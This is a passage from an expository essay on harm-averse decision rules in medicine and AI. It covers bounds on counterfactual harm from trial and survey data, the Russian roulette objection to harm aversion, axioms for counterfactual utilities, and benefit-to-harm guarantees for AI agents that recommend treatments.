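| 1/3 | 0.14 | w = 2.1 |
| 1 (non-negative correlation) | 0.10 | w = 3 |
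| 3 | 0.058 | w = 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.025 | w = 11.8 |
| Infinite (monotonicity) | 0 | Any weight |

No trial can reveal θ, but a doctor can ask how strong an assumption the decision needs. At w = 2, treatment is worthwhile if e is at most 0.15, or equivalently if the odds ratio is at least about 0.26. At that threshold, treatment would succeed for 70% of the patients who would have recovered anyway and 90% of those who would not. A doctor who finds it implausible that the drug works so much better for the sickest patients can treat. At w = 4, the odds ratio must be at least 1.9, so the doctor needs evidence that the same patients tend to do well under both actions.

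Wu and colleagues use the ordinary correlation coefficient instead. Scauda and colleagues find this harder to interpret than the odds ratio, because the success rates restrict the values the correlation can take but not those the odds ratio can take. In the running example, the correlation must lie between -0.5 and 0.5, so an analyst could assume an impossible value such as 0.6.

These assumptions can also change who gets treated first under a harm limit, because the priority score divides the treatment effect by the bound on harm. In Scauda and colleagues' six-cell example, assuming a non-negative correlation moves group 1 patients on treatment A from third place to second.

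### Adding records of what people choose

A trial overrides people's own choices, but those choices may reflect unrecorded facts about their health. If people do better on average when they choose for themselves than they would if everyone took the treatment, some of those who declined it must have been better off without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) use this reasoning in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* to explain how observational data can raise the lower bound on harm.

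Let p be the success rate when people choose for themselves. The harmed share is at least p - m1, and by similar reasoning at least m0 - p. Observational data also add two upper limits. Anyone whom treatment harms is either a taker who did badly or a decliner who did well. Anyone whom it saves is either a taker who did well or a decliner who did badly, and the harmed share equals the saved share minus t. The bounds that Tian and Pearl derived from both kinds of data are therefore

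L = max(0, m0 - m1, p - m1, m0 - p)

U = min(m0, 1 - m1, takers ill + decliners well, takers well + decliners ill - t)

where the last two terms use shares of the whole population. Other combinations of data and assumptions require new formulas, which Bellot and Dhir hope to replace with their neural network.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) use these bounds to derive the harm rates in their invented example of the drug that harms some men but no women. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. From the trial alone, the drug could harm up to 21% of either sex. After the drug is approved, a survey finds that 70% of men and 70% of women take it. Among those who take it, 70% of men and 27% of women survive. Among those who decline it, 70% of both sexes survive.

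Takers who survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. Only 49% of men survive in the trial when everyone gets the drug, so all the survivors are takers, and every man who would decline the drug would die on it. Without the drug, 70% of these decliners survive. Those survivors make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, so the drug harms exactly 21% of men. The same subtraction gives every figure in the table.

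| | Share of their sex | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who take it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who take it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

No woman is harmed, because female decliners would all survive on the drug and female takers would all die without it.

Observational data also allow a test of monotonicity that a trial does not. If the drug harms nobody, p must lie between m0 and m1. Among women p is 40%, between 21% and 49%, so the women's data pass the test, although passing does not prove that a drug is harmless. Among men p is 70%, which proves that the drug harms some of them.

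The example is unusual in giving a single value for harm. Dawid and Senn show that combined data give one only if, among takers and among decliners, the outcome of one of the two actions is certain. They then keep the trial results but change the survey so that takers who recover are 20% of the population and decliners who recover are 10%. Harm now lies between 0 and 12%, which is narrower than the trial's 0 to 21% but still an interval.

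The figures for men are also at the limit of what the assumptions behind the bounds allow. If 72% of male takers had survived instead of 70%, surviving takers would have been 50.4% of all men, which would contradict those assumptions because only 49% of men survive when everybody gets the drug. If 60% of male takers had survived, harm would have been between 14% and 21%.

### Objections to combining the data

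The method assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population. It also assumes that people respond to a drug the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this, because taking part in a study can create fears and expectations that affect the response, and trials recruit patients by strict health criteria.

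Dawid and Senn consider the assumptions implausible in practice. They cite TARGET, an osteoarthritis drug study whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols at different centres. One part compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and the other compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways from the start, and even those who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in each part. A trial and a market survey would probably differ by more.

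A separate objection is that an analyst with these data should make better use of them. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud treat the patient's intention as a characteristic like age or sex. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose to take it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would decline it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows the answer, achieves 70% survival and harms nobody.

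Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that the combined data imply some harm exactly when treatment lowers average success among takers or among decliners. An analyst who looks only at the average effect in each group will therefore detect harm in the same cases, and will also learn which group suffers it. The theorem covers only whether the data prove any harm, so it does not give the upper bound that a maximin doctor needs.

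If the doctor can't find out what a man would choose, the value of knowing e is less clear. At w = 2 the gain from treating men is 0.28 - 2 × 0.21 = -0.14, so even the oracle rule withholds the drug. Dawid and Senn point out that survival among men would then be 21% instead of 49%, and they find it hard to see how this could be ethical. There is no uncertainty about harm here, so the whole loss of 28 percentage points comes from the harm weight.

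### What a single assumed model buys

An analyst who assumes a complete causal model replaces the interval with one number. Richens and colleagues did this in the aripiprazole study described earlier. With their parameters, lowering the dose from the most effective 19.3 mg a day to about 16.3 mg reduces the expected harm by 90% and the improvement by 2%.

The model adds two kinds of random variation to an average dose-response curve. One is variation in patients' sensitivity to the drug, which matters more at higher doses, and the other is noise that doesn't depend on the dose. The model gives this noise the same value for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the difference between the two outcomes. A patient then does worse on 19.3 mg than on no drug only if their sensitivity is at least 2.6 standard deviations below average, which is true of about 0.4% of patients.

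Without that assumption about the noise, many other couplings fit the trial data. The one with the most expected harm pairs patients in opposite order, so that whoever would do best without the drug does worst on it, and so on down the line. Scauda and colleagues use this "counter-monotone" coupling to compute the worst case. When outcomes under both actions are normally distributed and the two outcomes are jointly normal, the expected harm is

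S × [φ(z) - z × Φ(-z)], with z = average gain / S

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the share of the distribution below a given value, and S is the standard deviation of the individual gains. Under the counter-monotone coupling, S is the sum of the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Under the shared-noise model it comes from drug sensitivity alone.

Richens and colleagues give no figure for the noise because it cancels in their calculation. Suppose its standard deviation is 10 points on the symptom scale. The average improvement is 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and 10.2 points at 16.3 mg under any coupling, but the expected harm varies greatly with the coupling.

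| How outcomes with and without the drug are related | Harm at 19.3 mg | Harm at 16.3 mg | Harm removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same noise in both | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.3% |
| Independent | 2.07 | 2.06 | 0.5% |
| Counter-monotone | 4.10 | 4.07 | 0.7% |

With shared noise, 19.3 mg scores above no drug for harm weights up to about 2,000, but under the counter-monotone coupling it does so only up to about 2.5. The attractive trade-off also disappears, because the lower dose still gives up 2% of the improvement but now removes less than 1% of the harm.

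The counter-monotone coupling is probably too pessimistic for this drug, because it requires the patients who would improve most without treatment to fare worst on it. But the shared-noise model also makes a strong assumption. With noise of this size, it implies a correlation of 0.93 between a patient's outcomes at 19.3 mg and at zero, and lowering that correlation to 0.5 multiplies the expected harm by more than 150. With Scauda and colleagues' formulas, an analyst can set a lower limit on the correlation and compute the worst case above it, which would show how much the case for a lower dose depends on the assumed model.

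## Checking that the preference is one to hold

All of these methods assume that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes a simple case where acting on that preference looks like a mistake.

### One more chamber

A player has to fire a gun at their own head. The gun has six chambers, one of them loaded, and the player may swap it for a gun with seven chambers, one of them loaded. Swapping cuts the risk of death from one in six to one in seven. If the swap is the treatment and keeping the six-chamber gun is the baseline, the survival probabilities are m0 = 5/6 and m1 = 6/7, and their difference is t = 1/42.

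Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the outcomes with the two guns are independent. The probability that the swap saves a player who would have died is then 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and the probability that it kills one who would have lived is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If deaths caused by the swap count double (a harm weight of w = 1), the gain from swapping is 6/42 - 2 × 5/42 = -4/42, so the harm-averse player keeps the more dangerous gun.

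Other couplings fit the same odds. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 42, and the number settles what would happen with either gun. The player dies on 1 to 7 with the six-chamber gun, and on six of the 42 numbers with the seven-chamber gun. Which six depends on how the machine is wired.

| Fatal numbers, seven-chamber gun | Swap saves | Swap kills | Gain at w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
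| 1 to 6 | 1 in 42 | 0 in 42 | 1/42 |
| 7 to 12 | 6 in 42 | 5 in 42 | -4/42 |
| 37 to 42 | 7 in 42 | 6 in 42 | -5/42 |

The middle row has the same shares as independent guns, and the other two rows are the extremes. Across all compatible models, the gain therefore lies between -5/42 and 1/42. A maximin player refuses to swap because the worst case is negative. A player who minimises worst-case regret without randomising also refuses, because the midpoint, -2/42, is negative. If randomising is allowed, the minimax-regret player swaps with probability (1/42)/(6/42) = 1/6.

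A small improvement in the odds is not enough for these players. By the thresholds derived earlier, a maximin player with w = 1 wants the risk of death halved, which requires a gun with twelve chambers. A player using the regret rule without a coin requires nine. Under independence, any harm weight above 0.2 makes the player refuse the seventh chamber, so the result does not depend on counting deaths double.

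### The assumptions behind the objection

Gelman and Mikhaeil's argument combines four assumptions:

- Each player has a settled outcome for each gun, including the one they don't fire.
- The two outcomes are independent.
- Killing a player who would have lived counts for more than saving one who would have died.
- The player should maximise expected utility.

Together these imply that the player should keep the six-chamber gun. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject at least one of them.

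Rejecting independence is of little help to a cautious player, who would swap only if they knew that the harm probability was at most 1/42. Gelman and Mikhaeil reject the settled outcomes, which they think cannot be combined with extra weight on harm. Dawid and Senn would drop both the settled outcomes and the extra weight. Koch and colleagues accept the reasoning but deny that its conclusion is always absurd.

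### Axioms for preferences about what would have happened

Gelman and Mikhaeil also object that such utilities violate the classical axioms of decision theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Someone who violates these axioms may become a "money pump", paying for a series of trades that leaves them holding what they held at the start.

Under the four axioms, a person can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't reverse their order (independence), and neither do small enough changes in probability (continuity). Koch and colleagues keep all four axioms but redefine a prospect. It is usually a probability distribution over what actually happens, but they make it a distribution over the action taken and the outcomes under every available action.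 They prove that preferences over these larger prospects satisfy the axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

What they give up is an assumption that usually goes unstated, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires indifference between two prospects if, for the same kind of person, they involve the same action and the same distribution of actual outcomes. Adding it to the four axioms leads back to ordinary utility. Firing the seven-chamber gun carries a one-in-seven risk under every wiring of the machine, so a player who accepts the assumption doesn't care about the wiring. A harm-averse player does. The roulette example is in effect an argument for this fifth axiom. (A weaker version, which requires indifference only to how the potential outcomes are correlated, gives the additive utilities that trial data can evaluate.)

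The original axioms can still fail if we look only at actual outcomes. Koch and colleagues give an example equivalent to three dice with equally likely faces. A shows 2, 4 or 9, B shows 1, 6 or 8, and C shows 3, 5 or 7. Someone who only wants to beat the die they turned down prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since each wins with probability 5/9. Koch and colleagues reply that choosing A over B is a different prospect from choosing A over C, so the ranking of these larger prospects has no cycle. That is true, but the player might still pay a penny for each swap and end up with the die they began with. To avoid this, the player has to evaluate all three dice together. The ranking is then transitive, although the order of two options may depend on which others exist.

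A person who uses harm-penalised utility can't be caught in this pump, even if the baseline is always whatever they currently have. They accept a swap only if the rise in average utility outweighs the penalty for harm. Every accepted swap therefore raises average utility, so a series of them can't return to its starting point. The tuberculosis cycle arose because the doctor counted how many patients did better or worse and ignored by how much. On Sawant and Stensrud's six-point scale of outcomes, all three options have the same average, 3.5, so a doctor with harm-penalised utility would refuse every switch that harmed anyone. Harm aversion does still make people turn down improvements, as in the roulette case.

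However, this kind of consistency is easy to achieve. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, lists several supposed counterexamples to expected utility, including a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. They disappear once utility can depend on more than material goods, for instance on having been polite. Describing outcomes in more detail is often legitimate, but with enough detail almost any pattern of choices satisfies the axioms. Koch and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a harm-averse person need not be confused, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to become harm-averse.

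The theorem also doesn't justify the robust rules, because it concerns prospects whose full distribution is given, including the coupling. A maximin player who doesn't know how the machine is wired still violates the independence axiom, for the reason given earlier.

### Bail and lotteries

Koch and colleagues argue that the roulette result looks reasonable in other settings. They imagine a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. With the same numbers as before, 5/6 of arrestees avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 avoid it under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge might well refuse to impose bail, giving more weight to the harm that state coercion does than to the crimes it prevents.

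But the judge has another reason not to impose bail, because it burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, whether or not it changes their behaviour. Bail prevents only 1/42 of a rearrest per person on average, so an ordinary utility function that counts this burden as slightly worse than 1/42 of a rearrest gives the same decision. Koch and colleagues similarly note that a large enough burden from swapping guns would justify keeping the six-chamber gun. The bail example therefore doesn't isolate the preference in dispute. It would do so only if bail placed no burden on the arrestee, and then refusing to impose it would look much less natural.

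Their other example is a version of the Allais paradox. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both cases.

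A counterfactual utility can explain both choices. Koch and colleagues use one from regret theory, which adds to the money received, x, a term for how it compares with what the other option would have paid, y:

utility = x + 1 - exp(-λ × (x - y))

The number λ controls how steeply regret grows. Regret here means the feeling of having missed a payoff, not minimax regret. In the first choice, someone who gambles and loses knows they passed up a certain $3,000. In the second, both options usually pay nothing, and missing the $4,000 hurts more than missing the $3,000. What the person might have had instead differs between the two choices, so the second is not simply the first with smaller chances of winning.

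The explanation needs very strong regret. Koch and colleagues say that a λ of 0.003 or more reproduces both choices when the lotteries are independent. At 0.003, ending up with nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. The smallest λ that works is a little above 0.0023, and at that value the equivalent loss is still about $10,500. If people do choose this way, that is evidence about human psychology, but it doesn't settle which preference a hospital should build into an algorithm.

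Richens and colleagues give a better reason for the preference. Alice may mind a loss more when her assistant causes it than when the market does, because the assistant acts on her behalf. That reason doesn't apply when a player chooses their own gun. If an assistant were choosing, the player would presumably still ask for the seven-chamber gun, and would have little reason to complain afterwards about a swap they had asked for. Responsibility for causing harm seems to matter most when the person affected had no say.

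### What "first, do no harm" asks of a doctor

Koch and colleagues also present asymmetric utilities as a way to express the medical principle of doing no harm. In response, Mikhaeil (2026) asks in *The Application Matters* whether medical ethics contains such an asymmetric preference.

The words "first, do no harm" are not in the Hippocratic Oath or any other Hippocratic text. Mikhaeil cites Cedric Smith's history of the phrase, which traces it to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. The physician Louis Lasagna pointed out that, taken literally, it would deny important treatment to everyone, since only inert remedies are sure to be harmless. He recommended balancing gains against harms.

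The Hippocratic *Epidemics* has a related instruction for doctors, "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads it as a professional commitment to the individual patient. A doctor tries to further the patient's good, but stays within medicine and doesn't damage the patient's health for some other benefit. In modern ethics, patients should also weigh the benefits and risks by their own values. On this reading, the principle describes how a doctor should treat a patient, and doesn't specify how to weigh deaths caused against deaths prevented. Mikhaeil suggests that statisticians could do more good by estimating risks accurately and reducing inequalities in access to care.

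Sarvet and Stensrud reach a similar conclusion from a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. When outcomes are uncertain, Beauchamp and Childress equate wrongful harm with falling below a "standard of due care". Doctors often have several acceptable treatments, usually determined by trials of average outcomes. A doctor who picks one of two equally effective drugs meets the standard, even if some patients would have done better on the other. By that standard, treatments 1 and 2 from the running example would be equally acceptable.

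These arguments weaken the claim that harm-averse algorithms put an ancient medical rule into practice. They don't show the preference is wrong, since patients who weigh the risks themselves may decide they mind being killed by a drug more than dying of the disease. And a regulator who must approve or reject a drug for everyone can't leave the decision to a conversation between doctor and patient.

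### Whether the joint distribution is a fact

In the machine with 42 numbers, something settles in advance what each gun would do. But if a player spins the cylinder of one real gun and fires it, there may be no fact about where the other gun's cylinder would have stopped.

Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore propose stochastic potential outcomes, which give each player a probability of surviving with each gun instead of a fixed outcome. That probability is 5/6 with the six-chamber gun and 6/7 with the seven-chamber gun. An action harms someone if it lowers their probability of surviving. Swapping to the seven-chamber gun raises it for every player, so even a harm-averse player swaps.

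Drugs can still do harm on this view. If the allergy to treatment 2 is a trait that patients have beforehand, treatment lowers an allergic patient's chance of recovery from 50% to zero. Since 20% of patients are allergic, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as the harm probability calculated at the start. But if the reaction strikes any patient at random with probability 0.2, everyone's chance of recovery rises from 50% to 80%, and treatment 2 is no more harmful than treatment 1. Doctors can't foresee the reaction in either case, so the difference depends only on whether the reaction has a cause in the patient.

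Koch and colleagues raise several objections. Fixed and stochastic outcomes can imply the same distribution in the population, so randomness alone doesn't change the decision. The change comes from averaging a player's outcomes first and applying the harm weight afterwards, and there is more than one way to do this. Let p0 and p1 be the chances of survival with the old and new guns. One formula scores the swap 1 if p1 is higher and -2 if it is lower. Another scores it

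p1 × (1 - p0) - 2 × p0 × (1 - p1)

The two agree whenever both chances are 0 or 1, so both extend the original utility. For the roulette player, the first gives 1 and the second gives -4/42.

The first formula can also produce odd rankings. Suppose a treatment saves 40% of a population and kills the other 60%. The average chance of survival falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the score is -2, the same as for a treatment that kills everybody. This violates the independence axiom even over the larger prospects. Scoring each person separately and then averaging gives 0.4 - 2 × 0.6 = -0.8, but it requires knowing how chances differ between people, and much of that variation may come from unrecorded traits.

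Dawid and Senn reject joint distributions of potential outcomes more thoroughly. They argue that settled outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that happens. Even then, it would be hard to account for a doctor who chooses freely, or for events that affect the patient after treatment. They conclude that doctors should compare only success rates. Sarvet and Stensrud say that "we have no direct evidence that these principal strata exist". Even if the strata exist, patients almost never learn which one they belong to, so they can't tell afterwards how well a harm-averse policy served them. Nor can anyone compare two such policies by direct observation. Sarvet and Stensrud add that no sample, however large, can settle the choice between maximin, regret and a prior.

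Koch and colleagues answer that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers which preferences to have. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the question of existence. A decision-maker with these preferences has to rank two wirings of the machine that no experiment on players could tell apart.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise, agreeing with Dawid that a causal model should contain only variables that stand for real features of the world, and that such models need not be deterministic. Suppose the most detailed description of a cause has a hundred settings, and the setting determines the outcome. In a model that records only whether the cause is in setting 7, the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Removing the chance would require another variable that can vary freely alongside the first, but no such variable exists, because nothing is left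 to vary when the cause is in setting 7.

Unlike Dawid and Senn, Beckers thinks counterfactual probabilities still make sense in these models. If a model includes every cause of an outcome, any remaining randomness is specific to the single occasion. What happened under one action then tells us nothing further about what would have happened under another, so the potential outcomes are independent given the causes. This gives one coupling instead of a range. Beckers shows that several earlier suggestions, including one Dawid made in 2000, are equivalent to this.

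### What happens to the worst case

The table compares the views for the guns and for a drug trial with recovery rates of 50% and 80%. The third column applies if the patients differ only by chance, and the last applies if they may also differ in unknown traits.

| View | Harm from swapping guns | Harm of drug, chance only | Harm of drug, unknown traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled outcomes, any coupling | 0 to 6/42 | Does not apply | 0 to 0.2 |
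| Beckers | 5/42 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Gelman and Mikhaeil, average fall in chance | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Dawid and Senn | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Dawid and Senn object that a worst case over all couplings ranges over things that may not exist, and they think a doctor should simply treat when t is positive. Beckers's compromise doesn't fix the roulette player's choice. It makes independence the correct assumption for two guns whose workings we fully understand, so at w = 1 the harm-averse player still keeps the six-chamber gun, even though the coupling is no longer uncertain.

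The last column is the same for the first three views. If unknown traits might matter, the compatible models include some in which traits determine every outcome, and those models are enough to reach both ends of the interval. Measuring harm by the fall in a person's chance of recovery can't widen the interval, because that chance can't fall by more than the person's chance of recovering untreated or their chance of dying if treated. A doctor who knows nothing about the source of the variation should therefore use the same worst case under all three views.

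Partial knowledge can change the decision. Suppose a doctor learns that bad reactions to the drug are pure chance, so that every treated patient has an 80% chance of recovery, while unknown traits may still determine who recovers untreated. At worst, half of the patients were certain to recover untreated, and the drug lowers each one's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. The upper bound on harm falls from 0.2 to 0.1 under both Beckers's view and Gelman and Mikhaeil's. At w = 2, the worst-case gain rises from -0.1 to 0.1, so a maximin doctor prescribes the drug. Beckers expects complete causal models mainly for things people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

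For some drugs, an experiment can help separate traits from chance. Dawid and Senn describe Shumaker and Metzler's study of how well the body absorbed two versions of a medicine. Their double crossover design gave each version to the same subjects more than once, so they could tell recurring differences between people from chance variation. They found no evidence that the comparison differed from person to person, and the average over all subjects was a better guide to any individual than that individual's own results. The outcome was the drug's concentration in the blood, which researchers can measure repeatedly. For deaths, which happen only once, researchers would have to rely on biological evidence, such as a gene that predicts the reaction.

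## What the guarantees give an AI decision-maker

Like a doctor with trial results, an AI system that recommends treatments may have data on how often each action succeeds, but not on which patients would have done better without treatment. If it uses maximin, it can still guarantee a minimum ratio of benefit to harm, whichever model compatible with the data is true.

### A minimum ratio of benefit to harm

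Richens and colleagues propose that an agent without a causal model should penalise the upper bound on harm. They say that the agent will then never violate its chosen ratio of benefit to harm. For a yes/no outcome, the proof is short. The agent treats only if

t ≥ w × U

In every compatible model the true harm probability e is at most U, so t is also at least w × e. Adding e to both sides gives

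t + e ≥ (1 + w) × e

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is 1 + w times the expected harm.

Conversely, some compatible model has e equal to U, and the ratio falls short in that model if t is below w × U. Maximin therefore treats exactly the groups for which the data guarantee the ratio.

The same reasoning covers several actions and any utility scale. Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility after subtracting w times its worst-case harm. The baseline does no harm, so its score is its expected utility, and the chosen action scores at least as much. The chosen action's expected utility therefore exceeds the baseline's by at least w times its worst-case harm, and so by at least w times its true harm. This gain equals benefit minus harm, so the benefit is at least (1 + w) times the harm. The argument fails if the baseline is not one of the options.

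At w = 1 in the running example, the agent needs two units of benefit for each unit of harm. It chooses to treat, and the ratio of benefit to harm is 4 in the 10% model (0.4 to 0.1) and 2.5 in the 20% model (0.5 to 0.2). These ratios are averages over a group and don't protect individual patients from harm.

Minimax regret gives a weaker guarantee. A regret-minimising agent that doesn't randomise makes the same decisions as a maximin agent with half the harm weight, so it guarantees a ratio of only 1 + w/2. At w = 2, the guaranteed ratio is 2, while the required ratio is 3. The agent treats everybody in this case, and if the 20% model is true, the ratio is 2.5.

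Randomising weakens the guarantee further. Treating fewer patients reduces benefit and harm in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 2.5 in the 20% model however few the agent treats. At w = 10 the agent treats 15% of patients, although the required ratio is 11. It can guarantee only that benefit exceeds harm, which is true of any treatment with a positive average effect. A cap on the harm rate, such as the conformal limit described earlier, does not guarantee a ratio either, because it limits only how many people the policy harms.

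### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues give three theorems on whether an agent could avoid needless harm without reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent that maximises it might take such an action.

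Under their Theorem 2, harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment and at any positive weight, because the less harmful alternative would score higher. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true causal model.

Theorem 3 concerns agents that maximise ordinary expected utility. It assumes that the baseline and some other action have overlapping ranges of possible utility, so neither is better in every case. Some change in the environment can then make ordinary utility strictly harmful. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, and the two outcomes are independent. The drug harms a quarter of patients and withholding it harms none, but the agent is indifferent between the two and may prescribe the drug.

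Theorem 4 extends this to every "factual" objective, meaning any average score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. This includes rewards learned from human feedback. Suppose designers know that treatment 2 causes the allergic reaction, so they set a lower reward for a death after treatment 2 than for one after treatment 1. The agent correctly prefers treatment 1. Then the environment changes so that treatment 1 causes the reaction instead, while recovery rates stay at 80%. The reward still favours treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining would not help, because the outcome data look the same as before.

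Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a patient's health and learns partly from clinicians, who penalise actions that seem harmful compared with standard treatment. The assistant could appear safe in training and still choose needlessly harmful treatments if conditions later differed from those in training.

These results are narrower than they sound, because an agent that maximises expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when another action has exactly the same expected utility. Otherwise, no alternative would be as good. An agent that chose the baseline whenever the baseline tied for best would avoid the harm in the Theorem 3 example, but it still couldn't choose between treatments 1 and 2.

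Theorem 4 also needs a qualification, because it applies only if the baseline is unavailable or the agent sometimes prefers another action. Its proof compares two actions other than the baseline and requires the objective to rank them correctly. However, an objective that scores 1 for the baseline and 0 for everything else is factual, and an agent that maximises it always chooses the baseline. This choice cannot be strictly harmful because the baseline does no harm.

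### Two drugs with identical trial results

The same problem affects every decision rule that uses only interventional data, including maximin and minimax regret. The derivation below uses Richens and colleagues' definition of strict harm but does not appear in their paper.

Suppose drugs A and B both have a recovery rate of 80% in trials, compared with 50% for no treatment. In one model consistent with these results, drug A harms nobody and drug B harms 10% of patients. In another, drug A harms 10% and drug B harms nobody. Because both models produce the same trial results, a rule based only on those results gives the same decision in both.

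If the rule ever prescribes either drug, A or B, it is strictly harmful in the model where that drug is the harmful one, because the other drug achieves the same recovery rate with less harm. Tossing a coin between the drugs therefore makes the rule strictly harmful in both models. Only a rule that treats nobody is strictly harmful in neither model.

The argument works for any two drugs with identical results that beat the baseline, as long as U is above zero. It holds even if the environment stays the same after training. It stops applying only if the agent has information beyond the trials, such as biological evidence about which drug causes the reaction.

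Leaving everybody untreated would be a poor way to avoid strict harm, because at w = 1 either drug gains at least 0.1 over no treatment in every compatible model, even after the harm penalty. A maximin agent therefore prescribes one of the drugs, and it might pick the more harmful one. It still meets the guaranteed ratio, because the ratio compares the drug with no treatment, while strict harm compares it with the other drug. An AI system with only trial data can guarantee the ratio while treating patients, but it can't also guarantee that no equally effective option would have been less harmful.

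The definition of strict harm depends on exact ties. If drug B's recovery rate were 79%, prescribing drug A would no longer count as strictly harmful, however many people it harmed. But the possible loss would hardly change. At w = 1, a maximin agent would choose drug A, whose worst-case gain is 0.1 compared with 0.08 for drug B. If A turned out to harm 20% of patients and B none, the agent would gain 0.1 when it could have gained 0.29.

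### The cost in expected outcomes

Each action has the same success rate in every compatible model. For any fixed utility over outcomes, a policy therefore has the same expected utility in every model, and the same policy is best on average in all of them. For a costless treatment, that policy treats every group with a positive effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive it as the special case where a harm and an equal benefit have the same weight. A robust rule can match but not exceed this policy's average outcome.

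With yes/no outcomes, a maximin agent departs from the ordinary optimum only by keeping to the baseline instead of prescribing the most effective drug. Choosing a less effective drug would not reduce the possible harm, for the same reason that leapfrogging works.

An agent that keeps to the baseline limits who loses. At w = 2 in the running example, a maximin agent accepts 30 extra deaths per 100 patients to rule out harm to at most 20 people. If the no-harm model is true, accepting the extra deaths protects no one. People who doubt that the coupling is a real fact about patients would say that this holds under every model.

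Anyone monitoring the system after deployment will see the lower recovery rate but not the harm the system avoided. Monitoring also reveals little about the system's reasons. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone does not reveal how harmful an AI system believes its decisions to be, even if the system correctly predicts their effects in training. An overseer who sees the system prescribe a risky drug may therefore be unable to tell whether it has a low harm weight or believes that the drug does little harm.

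### Correct success rates for tested actions

The ratio guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true success rates. Suppose it believes that 80% of treated patients recover when the true figure is 70%. At w = 1, it treats. But t is actually 0.2 and U is 0.3, so in the worst model the benefit is 0.5 and the harm is 0.3. The ratio is about 1.7, below the guaranteed minimum of 2. The error makes the treatment look both more effective and less harmful than it is.

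If nobody has tested an action, the compatible models include one where it fails for everybody. Everyone who would have done well under the baseline is then harmed, and the gain is -(1 + w) × m0. A maximin agent therefore refuses every untested action unless the baseline never works. This seriously restricts a system that writes new advice or code for each user, since no trial has tested exactly what it is about to do. The system could instead treat many such actions as one type, as in a trial of access to a chatbot, but the guarantee would then cover only the average effect of that type.

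Testing new actions can harm the people who take part. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm aversion does not solve the problems of unsafe exploration, wrong models, or failures in new conditions.

Success rates can also change after deployment. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and blood pressure. In training, treatment 1 gives a good outcome for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. In one causal model that fits all the training data, the success rates for these patients are 80% with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In another such model, they are 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0, so treatment 0 is better.

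A new trial in patients who take the second drug would settle the question. Without one, the agent can only bound the new success rates. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, derive such bounds from experiments in other environments and use them to rule out actions that cannot be best. Their limit on the agent's losses holds only if the bounds are valid, which depends on correct assumptions about how the environments differ.

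If the coupling changes but the success rates stay the same, it does not matter to a maximin agent, because the ratio guarantee already covers every coupling. Richens and colleagues use this kind of change in Theorem 4 to argue against factual objectives.

### Uncertainty that experiments can reduce

An agent that is unsure of the success rates can protect itself by considering several theories and using the most pessimistic plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Each theory assigns a probability to any set of observations and a probability that a proposed action will lead to harm. Harm can be any yes/no event the designers choose. The agent gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as data arrive.

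To decide which theories are still plausible, the agent ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The agent then rejects an action if any theory it kept gives that action too high a probability of harm.

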